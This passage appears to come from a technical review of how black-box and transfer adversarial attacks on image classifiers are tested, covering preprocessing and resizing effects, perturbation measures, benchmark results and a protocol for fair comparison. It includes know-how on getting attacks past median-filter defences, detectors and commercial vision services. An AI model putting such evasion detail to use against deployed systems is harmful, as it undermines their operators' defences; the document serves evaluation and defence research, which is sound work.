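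Their attack got past the median filter and the detectors. To hide a different picture, an attacker has to move the median a long way, which can mean changing up to half the pixels in each window. An adversarial perturbation moves the median only slightly. Few pixels have values between the old median and the new one, so the attacker has to change few of them. The detectors fail for a similar reason. One of them shrinks the picture, enlarges it again and measures the difference from the original. The differences were about the same for attacked pictures as for untouched ones.

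Whether the median filter failed again depends on the measure. With the filter in place, the adapted HopSkipJump needed a smaller perturbation than the attack on the network alone in the reported measure (1.24 against 1.78), but one about twice as large in plain L2 (3.72 against 1.78). The filter also made the attack harder at a fixed picture size, where the choice of measure doesn't matter, raising the required distance to 2.8 times that for the undefended resizer.

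The random filter did not make the attack easier. On average, it gives every pixel in the window the same weight, which leaves no low-weight pixels for an attacker to exploit. Two ordinary resizers, OpenCV's area method and Pillow's linear method with its widened window, did not make the attack easier either. Gao and colleagues tested these two with a white-box attack and found that full resolution gave it no advantage in the reported measure. The network behind these resizers remains as vulnerable as it was on its own.

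### Keeping one limit for every network

RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist attacks, compares networks with different input sizes. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) apply an L-infinity limit of 4/255 to every ImageNet network, whatever array size its preprocessing produces. They acknowledge that different preprocessing makes the attacker's search space "not fully comparable", but treat input size as a design choice, like architecture. They justify the single limit by noting that an L-infinity limit constrains each value independently.

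A simple model shows when this argument works. Suppose that a network with a 448-pixel input averages each 2-by-2 block and then runs a 224-pixel classifier on the result. The gradient at each pixel is a quarter of what it is at 224 pixels, but there are four times as many pixels. For small changes, an L-infinity attack can alter the classifier's score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This sum stays the same, so the L-infinity limit is equally strict at both sizes. An L2 attack can alter the score by at most ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient. This length halves, so the same L2 limit is twice as strict on the larger image.

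If a network uses the fine detail in a larger picture, however, the sum of its gradients can grow with the input size, and the attacker gains from every added pixel. Croce and colleagues accept this as a consequence of the designer's choice. That is reasonable in a ranking of defences, where each network's designer picks the input size and should be judged on the result. In a comparison of attacks, nobody chose the size to make an attack look better or worse, so this reasoning doesn't justify testing one attack at 224 pixels and another at 896.

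Small differences in preprocessing can change a network's accuracy even without an attack. Croce and colleagues found that changing the version of PyTorch or its image library altered ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16%, or about eight of their 5,000 images. They suspect that resizing caused the difference, and they kept the versions fixed.

### Are larger pictures easier to attack?

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (June 2026) tested this directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used three datasets: VegSeed, with 4,500 pictures of vegetable seeds in 15 classes; Food-30, with 15,000 pictures of 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, where the network has to identify the generator. They shrank the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained separate networks for each size, with four architectures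 and four levels of defence, for a total of 192 networks.

They attacked each network with a white-box gradient method that stopped as soon as the label changed, and recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of the images had changed label. For the most resistant network at each size, this error fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB as image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values grows.

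Mean squared error is the square of the RMS change, so it already divides by the number of values. Converting the same results to L2 length reverses the trend:

| Dataset | RMS change, 64 pixels | RMS change, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 levels | 1.7 levels | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 levels | 1.9 levels | 1.97 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 levels | 0.5 levels | 0.93 | 1.25 |

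On larger images, an attacker needs a smaller change per value but a larger L2 norm overall. The L2 trend is less regular, since VegSeed's norm dips to 2.22 at 128 pixels before rising. The most resistant network also sometimes differs between sizes, so each row can mix the effect of size with that of architecture.

Results from one of the four architectures suggest that resizing alone can produce much of this pattern. This architecture uses CLIP, an image model trained on pictures with captions, and resizes every picture to 224 pixels first, so CLIP always receives the same number of values. On Food-30, with no defence, the RMS change needed still fell by a factor of 2.6 between 64 and 400 pixels, while the L2 length rose by a factor of 2.4. Resizing may not explain all of this, because the larger files contained more detail and the researchers trained a new final classifier for each size.

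Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also compared targeted and untargeted attacks at each image size, which avoids the problem because both attacks change the same number of values. On VegSeed, the average targeted attack needed 3.8 times the squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On Food-30, the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but on ResynthDB it rose from 3.5 to 3.9.

### What can a tester measure instead?

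At the system input, ‖δ‖ measures the change to the file that the attacker sends and that a person might look at. It includes every change, even those wasted on pixels the resizer ignores, so it reflects an attack's inefficiency. But an L2 limit at the system input is stricter for larger images. ImageNet photographs vary in size, so a single limit would make some harder to attack than others for a reason unrelated to their content.

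Measuring at the model input means shrinking both pictures first and taking ‖t(x + δ) − t(x)‖. Every photograph then has the same number of values, and the result shows how much the attack had to change the network's input. This measure misses any change that the preprocessing removes. If nearest-neighbour resizing shrinks each side by a factor of 4, an attacker could repaint 15 of every 16 pixels and ruin the photograph, and the measured change would still be zero. The tester also needs to know the preprocessing t, so the measure can't be used on a closed commercial service. Networks with 224-pixel and 299-pixel inputs also remain hard to compare in L2.

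A tester can correct for image size by dividing the squared L2 length by the number of pixel values, or the plain L2 length by the square root of that number. Dividing the plain length by the full number overcorrects, so a uniform change of one grey level would look four times smaller at 896 pixels than at 224. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, states the largest L2 distance possible for his 384-pixel pictures, about 665, which lets readers make the correction.

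Even with the correct division, an attacker benefits from adding pixels that the resizer ignores, as the experiment with faces showed. Fixing the picture size prevents this. A 2019 contest measured every entry at 299 by 299 pixels, although the networks under attack had various input sizes. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Wu, Gazo and colleagues, 2019) describes the score as the length of the colour change at each pixel, averaged over the picture. For the same L2 length, this average is lower when the changes are concentrated in fewer pixels. Changing every pixel by 4 levels scores 4, while changing a sixteenth of the pixels by 16 levels scores 1. The winning team in the targeted track confined its changes to a small continuous region of each picture to lower its score.

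## Do comparisons of transfer attacks have the same fault?

Many tests of transfer attacks also skip the target's preprocessing, but restoring it causes fewer problems for a transfer attack than for a query-based one. In the threat model of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker sends the target no queries while making the image. The gradients come directly from a surrogate model, so a larger photograph doesn't use up a query budget. The target never receives the trial images, so its resizer can't disrupt the search by making two of them identical. Only the finished image has to be a valid file.

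That image still has to pass through the target's resizing and cropping, which may weaken the perturbation or remove part of it. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, counts a transfer as successful if f(x) ≠ f(x + δ), where the attacker has computed δ on the surrogate. For an uploaded file, the condition is

f(t(x)) ≠ f(t(x + δ)).

### How much does the preprocessing cost?

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) measured this with TA-Bench, its benchmark of more than 30 transfer methods. It cites four earlier papers that fed adversarial images directly to the target model and two that only resized them to the target's input size. In TA-Bench, the attacker knows the target's training data but not its preprocessing, architecture or weights. Every target keeps its official preprocessing, which for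 ResNet-50 means resizing images to 256 pixels and cropping them to 224.

The adversarial examples were made on a ResNet-50 surrogate with I-FGSM, a basic attack that moves each pixel value in small steps in the direction that raises the surrogate's error. The test used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that every target classified correctly, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 100 steps of one grey level each. Pixel values in an 8-bit picture are whole numbers and stay whole after these steps, so saving the result as a PNG loses nothing, although JPEG compression still could.

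On average, the targets correctly classified 86.16% of the adversarial images without preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The average success rate therefore fell from 13.84% to 12.21%, a loss of 1.63 percentage points, or about 12% of the successes.

The true loss may be even smaller, because the 13.84% would include any mistakes a network makes on unaltered pictures when a tester removes its usual preprocessing. Running the unaltered pictures through both versions of each target would show how many of these mistakes there were.

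The loss could be larger for full-size photographs, however, because shrinking a large image can remove much more of the perturbation than enlarging a small one. ResNet-50's preprocessing enlarges a 224-pixel adversarial image to 256 pixels and cuts off the edges. The network then receives the central 196 by 196 pixels stretched to 224, with the perturbation slightly blurred but mostly intact.

Li and colleagues report similar losses for other surrogates and methods, but the only before-and-after rates in their text are the two averages for I-FGSM. They show the results for individual targets in a chart.

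### Why shouldn't the attacker crop?

An attacker who doesn't know the target's preprocessing still has to choose how to preprocess images for the surrogate. Li and colleagues recommend resizing each image to the surrogate's default size without cropping, which they call "a safe choice". They don't explain why cropping is less safe, but one reason is that the surrogate's gradient is zero at the pixels cropping removes, so a gradient-based attack leaves them unchanged.

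Suppose the surrogate resizes an 896-pixel photograph to 256 pixels and crops it to 224. The pixels outside the crop don't affect the surrogate's output, so their gradient is zero and I-FGSM never changes them. They form a border 56 pixels wide, which covers 23% of the photograph. If the target crops in the same way, this doesn't matter. If the target shrinks the whole photograph instead, almost a quarter of its input contains no perturbation.

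Without the crop, the attack perturbs the whole photograph, so any part that the target keeps is perturbed. Changing the border leaves less of the allowed change for the rest of the image under an L2 limit, but not under an L-infinity limit. The loss under L2 is the same small loss that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for attacks unaware of a crop.

Unused pixels cause a similar problem when the attacker computes the gradient through the surrogate's resizer. With plain bilinear resizing from 896 to 224 pixels, the surrogate uses only a quarter of the photograph's pixels, so I-FGSM changes only those. If the target shrinks the same photograph to 256 pixels, it uses a different set. With the usual formula for centred grids, the changed pixels carry on average only a quarter of the weight in the target's sums. An attacker can avoid this by giving the surrogate a resizer that averages over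 every pixel, or by computing a small perturbation and enlarging it.

### Does the order of the methods change?

Li and colleagues rank the methods only with preprocessing, so their experiment can't show whether the order would change without it. Methods with similar results could swap places. The ranking covers plain I-FGSM and ten methods that alter its gradient calculation, all on the ResNet-50 surrogate, and six of the ten gaps between neighbours are smaller than 1.63 points. But a swap requires one method to lose more than its neighbour, because equal losses would leave the order unchanged.

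Preprocessing may weaken some transfer attacks more than others. Some methods compute the gradient on altered copies of the picture, such as randomly resized or shifted ones, to find perturbations that still work after such changes. These methods should lose less to an unfamiliar resizer or crop. If so, a test that skips preprocessing underrates them relative to other attacks.

The choice of optimizer changed the ranking of methods far more. Li and colleagues combined I-FGSM with random noise, resizing and shifting, random dropping of patches of the perturbation, and a form of momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They then added other methods to both plain I-FGSM and this combined optimizer. The table shows average success rates calculated from their results for the ResNet-50 surrogate, all with the targets' default preprocessing.

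| Method added to the optimizer | With plain I-FGSM | With the stronger optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| LGV | 25.2% | 68.2% |
| SGM | 27.4% | 68.0% |
| NAA | 29.7% | 62.0% |
| FIA | 31.5% | 61.8% |
| MoreBayesian | 36.6% | 72.9% |
| RFA | 52.5% | 57.0% |

With the stronger optimizer, RFA, which uses a surrogate trained to resist attacks, falls from first place to last. NAA, FIA and RFA all then do worse than adding no method. Changing the optimizer raises the basic attack's success rate by 52 points, about 32 times the measured effect of preprocessing.

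Some comparisons also gave one method more computation than the others. The VT method calculates 20 gradients at each step and averages them. When Li and colleagues gave simple baselines the same number of gradient calculations and the same kinds of altered copies as VT and two similar methods, the baselines did better than all three. The published advantage of these methods probably came mostly from averaging, which any attack could use.

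The perturbation limit also affects success rates. Raising it from 8/255 to 16/255, a common setting in earlier papers, increased plain I-FGSM's success rate from 12.2% to 23.0%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also warns that untargeted tests at 16/255 can overestimate how well attacks transfer. It adds targeted tests at the same limit, and others at 4/255 as a deliberately harsh check.

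### What happened on commercial services?

A test on a commercial service automatically includes the preprocessing. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large test of this kind in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, a paper presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings. With 200 original pictures, this produced 36,000 adversarial images for object classification and another 36,000 for gender classification. They cropped the object pictures to 512 by 512 pixels and the faces to 384 by 384, both larger than the usual 224-pixel array.

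Scoring the answers was difficult because each service returns several labels, which may not match ImageNet's. A picture labelled "baseball" in ImageNet might come back as "sports". For each service, Mao and colleagues made a list of acceptable labels and ignored labels below a confidence threshold (50% for Google and Amazon, 10% for Alibaba and Baidu). They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, and as matched if the service returned the surrogate's wrong label.

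The average results for object classification, with ResNet surrogates, were:

| Service | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An image can be matched without being misclassified, because a service may return both the correct label and the wrong one. The misclassification rate also includes any images that a service would have misclassified without an attack. Mao and colleagues advise against using these figures to compare the services, because the figures depend on the classes, label lists and thresholds.

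The rates don't measure how much the preprocessing reduced the attacks' success. In their slides, Mao and colleagues call the services' preprocessing "nontransparent", and they couldn't switch it off for comparison. The low averages could equally be due to differences between the surrogates and the services' networks, or to the inclusion of weak attacks.

The ranking of attacks has a different weakness, which is that the attacks did not change the pictures by equal amounts. FGSM, which takes a single step of the full allowed size, had a misclassification rate 12 points higher than CW2, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. Mao and colleagues suggest that the gradient at the original picture may be what transfers best. But they also found a correlation of 0.8 between a perturbation's L2 length and the misclassification rate. FGSM may have had the higher rate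 largely because its perturbations were larger, and a comparison at equal L2 length would test this.

Later work supports some of Mao and colleagues' conclusions. They found no single best surrogate architecture among Inception, VGG and ResNet, which contradicted an earlier claim that VGG networks were best. VGG had no general advantage in TA-Bench either, where plain I-FGSM succeeded on 8.8% of the images with a VGG-19 surrogate and 12.2% with ResNet-50. The higher success rates at 16/255 also fit Mao and colleagues' finding that larger perturbations transfer better. Li and colleagues did find that vision transformers, which the earlier study hadn't tested, generally made better surrogates than convolutional networks.

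TA-Bench doesn't retest single-step attacks, because it runs every optimizer for 100 steps. It also doesn't confirm the rates on the four services, because its targets are local models. The 2022 figures are best read as a record of results at that time.

### Does TransferBench fix the problem?

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) examines hybrid attacks, which compute an adversarial image on several surrogates, send it to the target, and use the answer to adjust each surrogate's weight in the next attempt. Papers on these attacks report high success rates with only a few queries.

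According to *TransferBench* (NeurIPS 2025), earlier tests were too optimistic because they didn't examine how the choice of surrogates affects the result, left out targets trained to resist attacks, and didn't check whether the queries helped. The benchmark covers 17 settings on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. These include surrogates and targets from the same family of architectures, surrogates and targets from different families, and targets trained to resist attacks.

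The similarity between the surrogates and the target explained most of the success. On their poster, Brau and colleagues report that success rates dropped sharply when the surrogates came from different families than the target. The queries added little, since a simple baseline that weighted every surrogate equally and used queries only to check whether an image had worked outperformed the methods that adjusted the weights. An attacker might therefore gain more from knowing the target's architecture than from a better algorithm, and a test that includes a model closely related to the target among the surrogates gives the attacker that knowledge.

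Targets trained to resist attacks remained difficult. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested 13 black-box attacks and found that even the most advanced struggled against simple versions of such training. Similarly, TA-Bench's stronger optimizer, used on ResNet-50, reduced the average accuracy of ordinary networks to 35.70%, but that of three resistant networks only to 94.17%.

TransferBench doesn't clearly address image size or preprocessing. Brau and colleagues list surrogate selection, query budgets and target robustness among what their benchmark standardizes, but not resizing, cropping or file format. In the sample code on the poster, an attack receives the target, the surrogates, the images, the norm, the perturbation limit and the query budget, and returns an array of numbers. If every attack in a setting starts from the same array, none has an advantage in image size. But the sample code doesn't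 show whether the benchmark rounds the returned array to 8 bits, or resizes and crops it, before the target classifies it, so all the attacks could still have an advantage over a real attacker.

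## When does a hidden advantage change the ranking?

Testing at the model input can raise an attack's success rate without making it look better than its rivals, because the rivals may gain just as much. An attack's gain is its success rate with the advantage minus its success rate without it. When a paper compares attacks A and B,

reported lead of A = real lead of A + (A's gain − B's gain),

where the real lead is the one A would have if neither attack had the advantage. An attack that didn't have the advantage in the test has a gain of zero.

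A hidden advantage doesn't change the ranking if both attacks gain equally from it, although both scores are too high. If both have the advantage but one gains more, the ranking may be wrong even though the tester treated them alike. If only one attack has the advantage, its full gain counts toward its reported lead, and the comparison is clearly unfair.

Sitawarin and colleagues found nearly equal gains with nearest-neighbour resizing, which multiplied the distances of three untargeted attacks by 4.4 to 4.6 and left their order unchanged. Wu and colleagues found unequal losses on DeepAPI, where Square Attack and Bandits did worse but SimBA didn't.

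The formula also gives the difference in gains that would reverse a published ranking. In Krone and colleagues' test on Inception v3, where all the attacks worked at the model input, Square Attack would fall behind RIBA if it had gained just over 0.4 points more from the advantage than RIBA did. It would fall behind SimBA only if it had gained almost 15 points more than SimBA did.

### An example with invented figures

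Suppose attack A succeeds on 95% of the images at the model input and 40% at the system input. Attack B succeeds on 90% and 60%. These figures are invented, but they show how far a mismatch can distort a comparison:

| Invented figures | B at the model input (90%) | B at the system input (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A at the model input (95%)** | A leads by 5 points | A leads by 35 points |
| **A at the system input (40%)** | A trails by 50 points | A trails by 20 points |

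A leads B by 5 points when both are tested at the model input, and trails by 20 when both are tested at the system input. The first result applies to the network alone, and the second to a service that accepts files. Testing A at the model input and B at the system input gives A a 35-point lead, because A gains 55 points from being tested at the model input, which outweighs its 20-point deficit.

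A researcher could create the mismatch by accident, for example by running a new attack on resized arrays and copying a competing attack's success rate from a paper that attacked full-size files.

### When an equal handicap changes the order

Multiplying the number of queries every attack needs by the same factor can still change which one wins within a fixed query budget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that at the model input attack C succeeds on 50% of the images within 1,000 queries and 99% within 10,000, while attack D succeeds on 70% and 90%. C wins with a budget of 10,000 queries. If both attacks need ten times as many queries on full-size files, their success rates within that budget fall to 50% and 70%, and D wins by 20 points.

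A hidden advantage changes the ranking only if the attacks' success curves cross. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) lists the median L2 distances from the original image for three label-only attacks after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. HopSkipJump had the smallest distance each time, followed by Sign-OPT and then the Boundary Attack, in both untargeted and targeted tests. Slowing all three attacks tenfold would therefore have left their order at 10,000 queries unchanged.

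A shared advantage can also hide a ranking by bringing every attack's success rate close to 100%. Suya and colleagues report that almost all the transfer attacks they tested reached nearly 100% on ordinary networks with a generous perturbation limit. Against a network trained to resist attacks, the success rates of the best and worst differed by as much as 30 percentage points. *RobustBlack* similarly argues that results against stronger defences contradict the conclusions of earlier benchmarks.

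### Giving both attacks the same surrogate models

The closest published example of a one-sided advantage is in Suya and colleagues' survey of 164 attacks (SaTML 2024). They reran a comparison in which only one of the two attacks had surrogate models.

The original comparison was between Square Attack and ODS-RGF, which Tashiro and colleagues proposed. Plain RGF estimates the target's gradient by testing random changes to the picture. ODS-RGF uses surrogates to choose better changes. It picks a random weighting of a surrogate's class scores, calculates which small change to the picture would raise the weighted sum fastest, and tests that change on the target. These changes move a network's scores in many different directions, whereas random noise often barely moves them.

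Tashiro and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 using 300 ImageNet images. ODS-RGF used four surrogate models (VGG19, ResNet34, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2), while Square Attack used none. In the targeted test with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,317.

Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same kind of help. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first sends the target an adversarial image computed on the surrogates, and runs Square Attack only if that fails. It succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's average. That would be the average if the first query succeeded on about 95% of the images and the rest took as many queries as Square Attack normally does.

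Tashiro and colleagues also tested plain RGF, so it's possible to compare the two methods with and without surrogates:

| Surrogate models | Square Attack | RGF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% success, 2,317 queries | 25.0% success, 2,971 queries |
| Four | 100% success, 117 queries (Hybrid-Square) | 97.7% success, 1,242 queries (ODS-RGF) |

Square Attack does better in both rows. RGF does better only when it has surrogates and Square Attack doesn't, and then only on queries. The plain RGF run was limited to 10,000 queries, against 60,000 for Square Attack, which lowers RGF's success rate, so the two rates can't be compared directly. A longer run wouldn't have closed the gap, because RGF had already used 10,000 queries without success on three-quarters of the images, which would put its average over all images above 8,000.

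Even ODS-RGF's lead on queries depends on leaving out its failures. Its 97.7% success rate means it failed on about seven of the 300 images. At the limit of 60,000 queries each, those failures alone would add 1,400 queries to the average, so the reported average of 1,242 can cover only the successes. Counting the failures at the full limit raises the average to about 2,600, more than Square Attack needed without any surrogates.

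Suya and colleagues reran only the targeted L-infinity test, so their statement that the result overturns the original paper's claims is too broad. Tashiro and colleagues had called their attack and Square Attack only "comparable" under L-infinity, where Square Attack won the untargeted test with 60 queries to 78. Their attack had its larger lead under L2, where it needed 1,285 queries in the targeted test and Square Attack needed 11,647. Neither group gave Square Attack surrogates for that test.

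Tashiro and colleagues disclosed the advantage by listing the number of surrogates beside each result and describing Square Attack as the best attack "when surrogate models are not allowed". They also compared ODS-RGF, which uses their idea, with P-RGF, an older attack, giving both the same single surrogate. In the targeted L-infinity test, ODS-RGF succeeded on 92.0% of the images and P-RGF on 65.3%. That result supports their way of choosing changes to test, and Hybrid-Square doesn't contradict it.

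This advantage was access to surrogate models, not knowledge of the model's input size. The experiment shows that a one-sided advantage can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often knowing the input size does so. The nearest equivalent for preprocessing is in Sitawarin and colleagues' results, where giving only Sign-OPT knowledge of the resizer put it ahead of a tuned HopSkipJump.

The two advantages also differ in how a tester can remove them. An attacker may have surrogate models, so a tester can give surrogates to every attack or to none and still describe a realistic threat. Letting every attack work at the model input also makes the comparison equal, but an attacker who has to upload a file can't work there.

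### More information doesn't guarantee a better result

An attack can also have more information than another and still perform worse. Suya and colleagues found an example in the top-k setting, where a service returns scores for only the k most likely classes. Commercial services often do this, but only one of the 164 attacks was designed for it.

An attacker who accepts any wrong label loses little in this setting, because the correct class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack is harder because the target class may not be on the list. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) proposes attacks for services with such restrictions. Its top-k attack, a version of NES, starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original image while keeping the target class on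 the list.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. NES uses a fixed threshold to decide when to move closer to the original, but a fixed threshold made Square Attack less effective, so they replaced it with one that halves after ten failed attempts in a row.

They then compared the two attacks with SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label. The service returned only the top class's score, and the top-k attacks could send up to 100,000 queries. The adapted Square Attack did much better than NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip beat it for most of the test. In a blog post, Suya and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their attack fails to outperform label-only attacks "in some settings".

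The paper presents this comparison as a chart and gives few numbers. Suya and colleagues mention a success rate of 20% for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries and over 30% for their own attack, but don't say how many queries their attack used, so we can't rank the attacks from these two figures.

Showing that an attack had an unfair advantage doesn't show that the advantage helped. The best possible attack with scores is at least as good as the best one without them, because an attacker can ignore the scores and run SignFlip. But a particular attack may do worse with scores if its designer used them badly. Knowledge of preprocessing doesn't always help either. In one of Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump did worse with knowledge of the resizer than without it.

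But more information usually helps. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests eleven black-box attacks on eight ballot classifiers. Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, left the lowest accuracy on five of the models, while a different attack did more damage on the other three. The paper attributes Square Attack's lead to the extra information, but Square Attack also searches differently from its rivals, so the test doesn't show how much the scores helped.

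### Equal in one respect, unequal in another

Some attacks may get far more computing time than others even when all run for the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues compared 11 transfer attacks, all variants of I-FGSM, in targeted tests on the network DenseNet201. Over 100 steps, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM, but it runs nearly twice as fast. When both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images, MIDI-FGSM completed about twice as many steps and did better.

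Longer runs helped some attacks much more than others. They raised MIDI-FGSM's success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, but raised that of SMIMI-FGSM, a stronger variant, only from about 75% to about 85%. SMIMI-FGSM stayed ahead when both attacks were given the same longer runs, so the short test had mainly exaggerated its lead.

The ranking of query-based attacks can change in the same way. BayesOpt uses a statistical model of earlier answers to choose its next query. Among label-only attacks on Inception v3, it beat the simpler RayS when both had few queries, but RayS won when running time was limited. When attacks could see the full scores, Square Attack beat the corresponding version of BayesOpt under both limits.

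Suya and colleagues conclude that the limit should apply to whichever resource the attacker is short of. An attacker who pays for each query or fears detection would care most about the number of queries, while someone with unlimited access to a model on their own hardware would care more about time.

### Does the survey record input size?

Suya and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only within the same threat model. They define threat models along four axes:

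| Axis | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Query access | No queries before the final image, or queries with answers |
| Feedback | Label only, scores for the top k classes, or all scores |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No, partial or complete overlap with the target's training data |
| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough |

The survey also notes whether an attack uses a pretrained surrogate. Feedback matters only to an attacker who can send queries, so the axes produce 24 combinations. The survey found no attacks for 12 of them.

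None of the axes covers the model's input size or whether pixel values are valid. Query access covers whether the attacker can send trial images, not what those images may contain. Feedback covers what the model returns. The two data axes describe the data for training surrogates, not the resizer in front of the target.

The survey therefore can't show how many of the 164 attacks operated at the model input. Its table puts Bandits, SimBA, Square Attack and the Parsimonious attack, all of which Wu and colleagues criticize, in the cell for attacks that receive all the scores and have no data of their own. A version of Square Attack that had to send full-size files would go into the same cell as the original, so comparing the two would count as fair under the survey's rule.

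*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) uses a similar rule for model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. The paper groups attacks by what the attacker knows and treats those in the same group as comparable. This works only if the categories include every kind of knowledge that affects the result. For image attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues' results show that this includes knowledge of the preprocessing.

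## How should a fair comparison be run and reported?

Suya and colleagues' rule, that attacks should compete only within the same threat model, works for uploaded images if the threat model also covers the image file. A tester can run such a comparison in five steps:

1. State what the attacker knows, may send and gets back. Besides the feedback and the query budget, this includes the preprocessing, the accepted file formats and whether the attacker may shrink the picture first to avoid the resizer.
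2. Put one query function in front of the target. It accepts only 8-bit images of a permitted size, saves and reloads each one, applies all the preprocessing, runs the network and returns only the permitted feedback.
3. Run every attack through this function, including the older attacks that serve as baselines.
4. Count every query, including those that find a starting image, fail or help to identify the preprocessing, and stop the attack at the budget.
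5. Save the finished image, reload it, classify it again and compare it with the original in whole grey levels. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.05, no value may differ by more than 12 levels. This check is the tester's, so it doesn't count towards the attacker's budget.

### One query function for every attack

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares gradient-based white-box attacks using a shared function that wraps the target network, counts every pass through it and stops the attack when it reaches the budget. The function then returns the best adversarial example found, because many published programs return only the last image they tried. Cinà and colleagues leave gradient-free attacks to future work, but think the benchmark may need few changes to include them.

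For black-box attacks, the function must return plain numbers, so no attack can calculate a gradient through the network. It also needs the file-saving step, which AttackBench's pseudocode doesn't have.

The function should reject an invalid image rather than repair it. If it silently clips 1.05 to 1.0, the attack continues its calculations as if it had sent 1.05, and that mismatch may cause a poor result. Rejection forces the tester to write a short adapter that clips and rounds, and the attack can then use the values it sent. The adapter has to clip before it rounds and converts, because 1.05 rounds to 268 on the 8-bit scale, and converting 268 to an 8-bit integer can wrap it around to 12, which turns a white pixel almost black.

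The limit check is exact for a PNG file. JPEG compression can change some pixel values by more than 12 levels without any attack, so a tester who uses JPEG should apply the limit to the pixels before compression and report doing so. The compressed file must still fool the classifier.

On a commercial service, the tester can save time by attacking several images at once. Wu and colleagues distinguish this from sending several queries at once for the same image, which requires redesigning the attack. A comparison should use only the first method, because the second tests a different attack from the published one.

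### Preprocessing known to all or to none

A comparison can give the details of the service's preprocessing to every attack or to none. If every attack has them, the test measures how much damage an attacker can do after learning how the service works. A company should test its own service this way, since it can't rely on its settings staying secret.

Some attacks, such as the one in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, already use this knowledge. Sitawarin and colleagues' method of attacking the shrunken picture can adapt older attacks to do the same for cropping and resizing. The adaptation doesn't always help, so the tester should run each older attack with and without it.

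If the preprocessing details are withheld from every attack, the test measures what an outsider can achieve. Any queries an attack uses to identify the preprocessing count toward its query total. One hidden service isn't enough, because a researcher who developed an attack at 224 pixels has already guessed the most likely input size. That guess gives less of an advantage when the test uses several networks with different input sizes and resizers.

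The difference between an attack's results in these two tests shows how much the knowledge helps it. An attack may rank first in only one of them, so any claim that it is the best has to specify the test.

A test at the model input is still valid for studying the network alone, if the paper labels it that way wherever it reports the result. Such a test can also represent a real attack. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, encrypted in a secure enclave, and can query it without limit. If the enclave accepts arrays directly, that attacker doesn't need an image file.

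### Testing one advantage at a time

A tester can measure each advantage by running every attack in eight settings:

| Treatment of every query | Attack changes the full-size photograph | Attack changes the resized array |
|---|---|---|
| None | F1 | M1 |
| Clipping | F2 | M2 |
| Clipping and 8-bit rounding | F3 | M3 |
| Clipping, rounding and JPEG compression | F4 | M4 |

F3 is an ordinary PNG upload. If each label stands for a success rate, the advantages are:

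- M3 − F3 for working at the model's input size
- F1 − F2 for sending out-of-range values
- F2 − F3 for sending values between the 256 levels
- F3 − F4 for avoiding JPEG compression.

The tester should compare the two columns in every row, because the advantages can interact. At its usual step size, the cosine version of SimBA makes changes too small to survive 8-bit rounding, so it would fail in both M3 and F3. A tester who compared only those two would see no advantage from working at the model's input size, although M2 − F2 could still be large.

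All eight settings need the same resizer, and it has to accept decimal values. The tester should attack only images that the network classifies correctly in every setting before the attack. Otherwise, mistakes caused by compression will count as successful attacks. An L-infinity limit can stay the same in both columns, but an L2 limit has to grow with the square root of the number of values. Adding JPEG compression raises the number of runs for Wu and colleagues' three attacks from 18 to 24.

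### Retuning the older attacks

An attack's published settings may suit only the image size its inventors used when choosing them. Bandits' tiles, Square Attack's one-pixel stripes and SimBA's step size can be poor choices for a full-size photograph. If a researcher tunes a new attack at full size and leaves the older ones at their 224-pixel settings, the new attack has another hidden advantage.

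Existing benchmarks carry old attack settings over to new conditions. Cinà and colleagues used each program's default settings, with few exceptions. *BlackboxBench* uses the settings recommended in the original papers and searches for reasonable values when a paper recommends none. These rules stop a tester from favouring one attack, but they don't ensure that the settings suit the new conditions.

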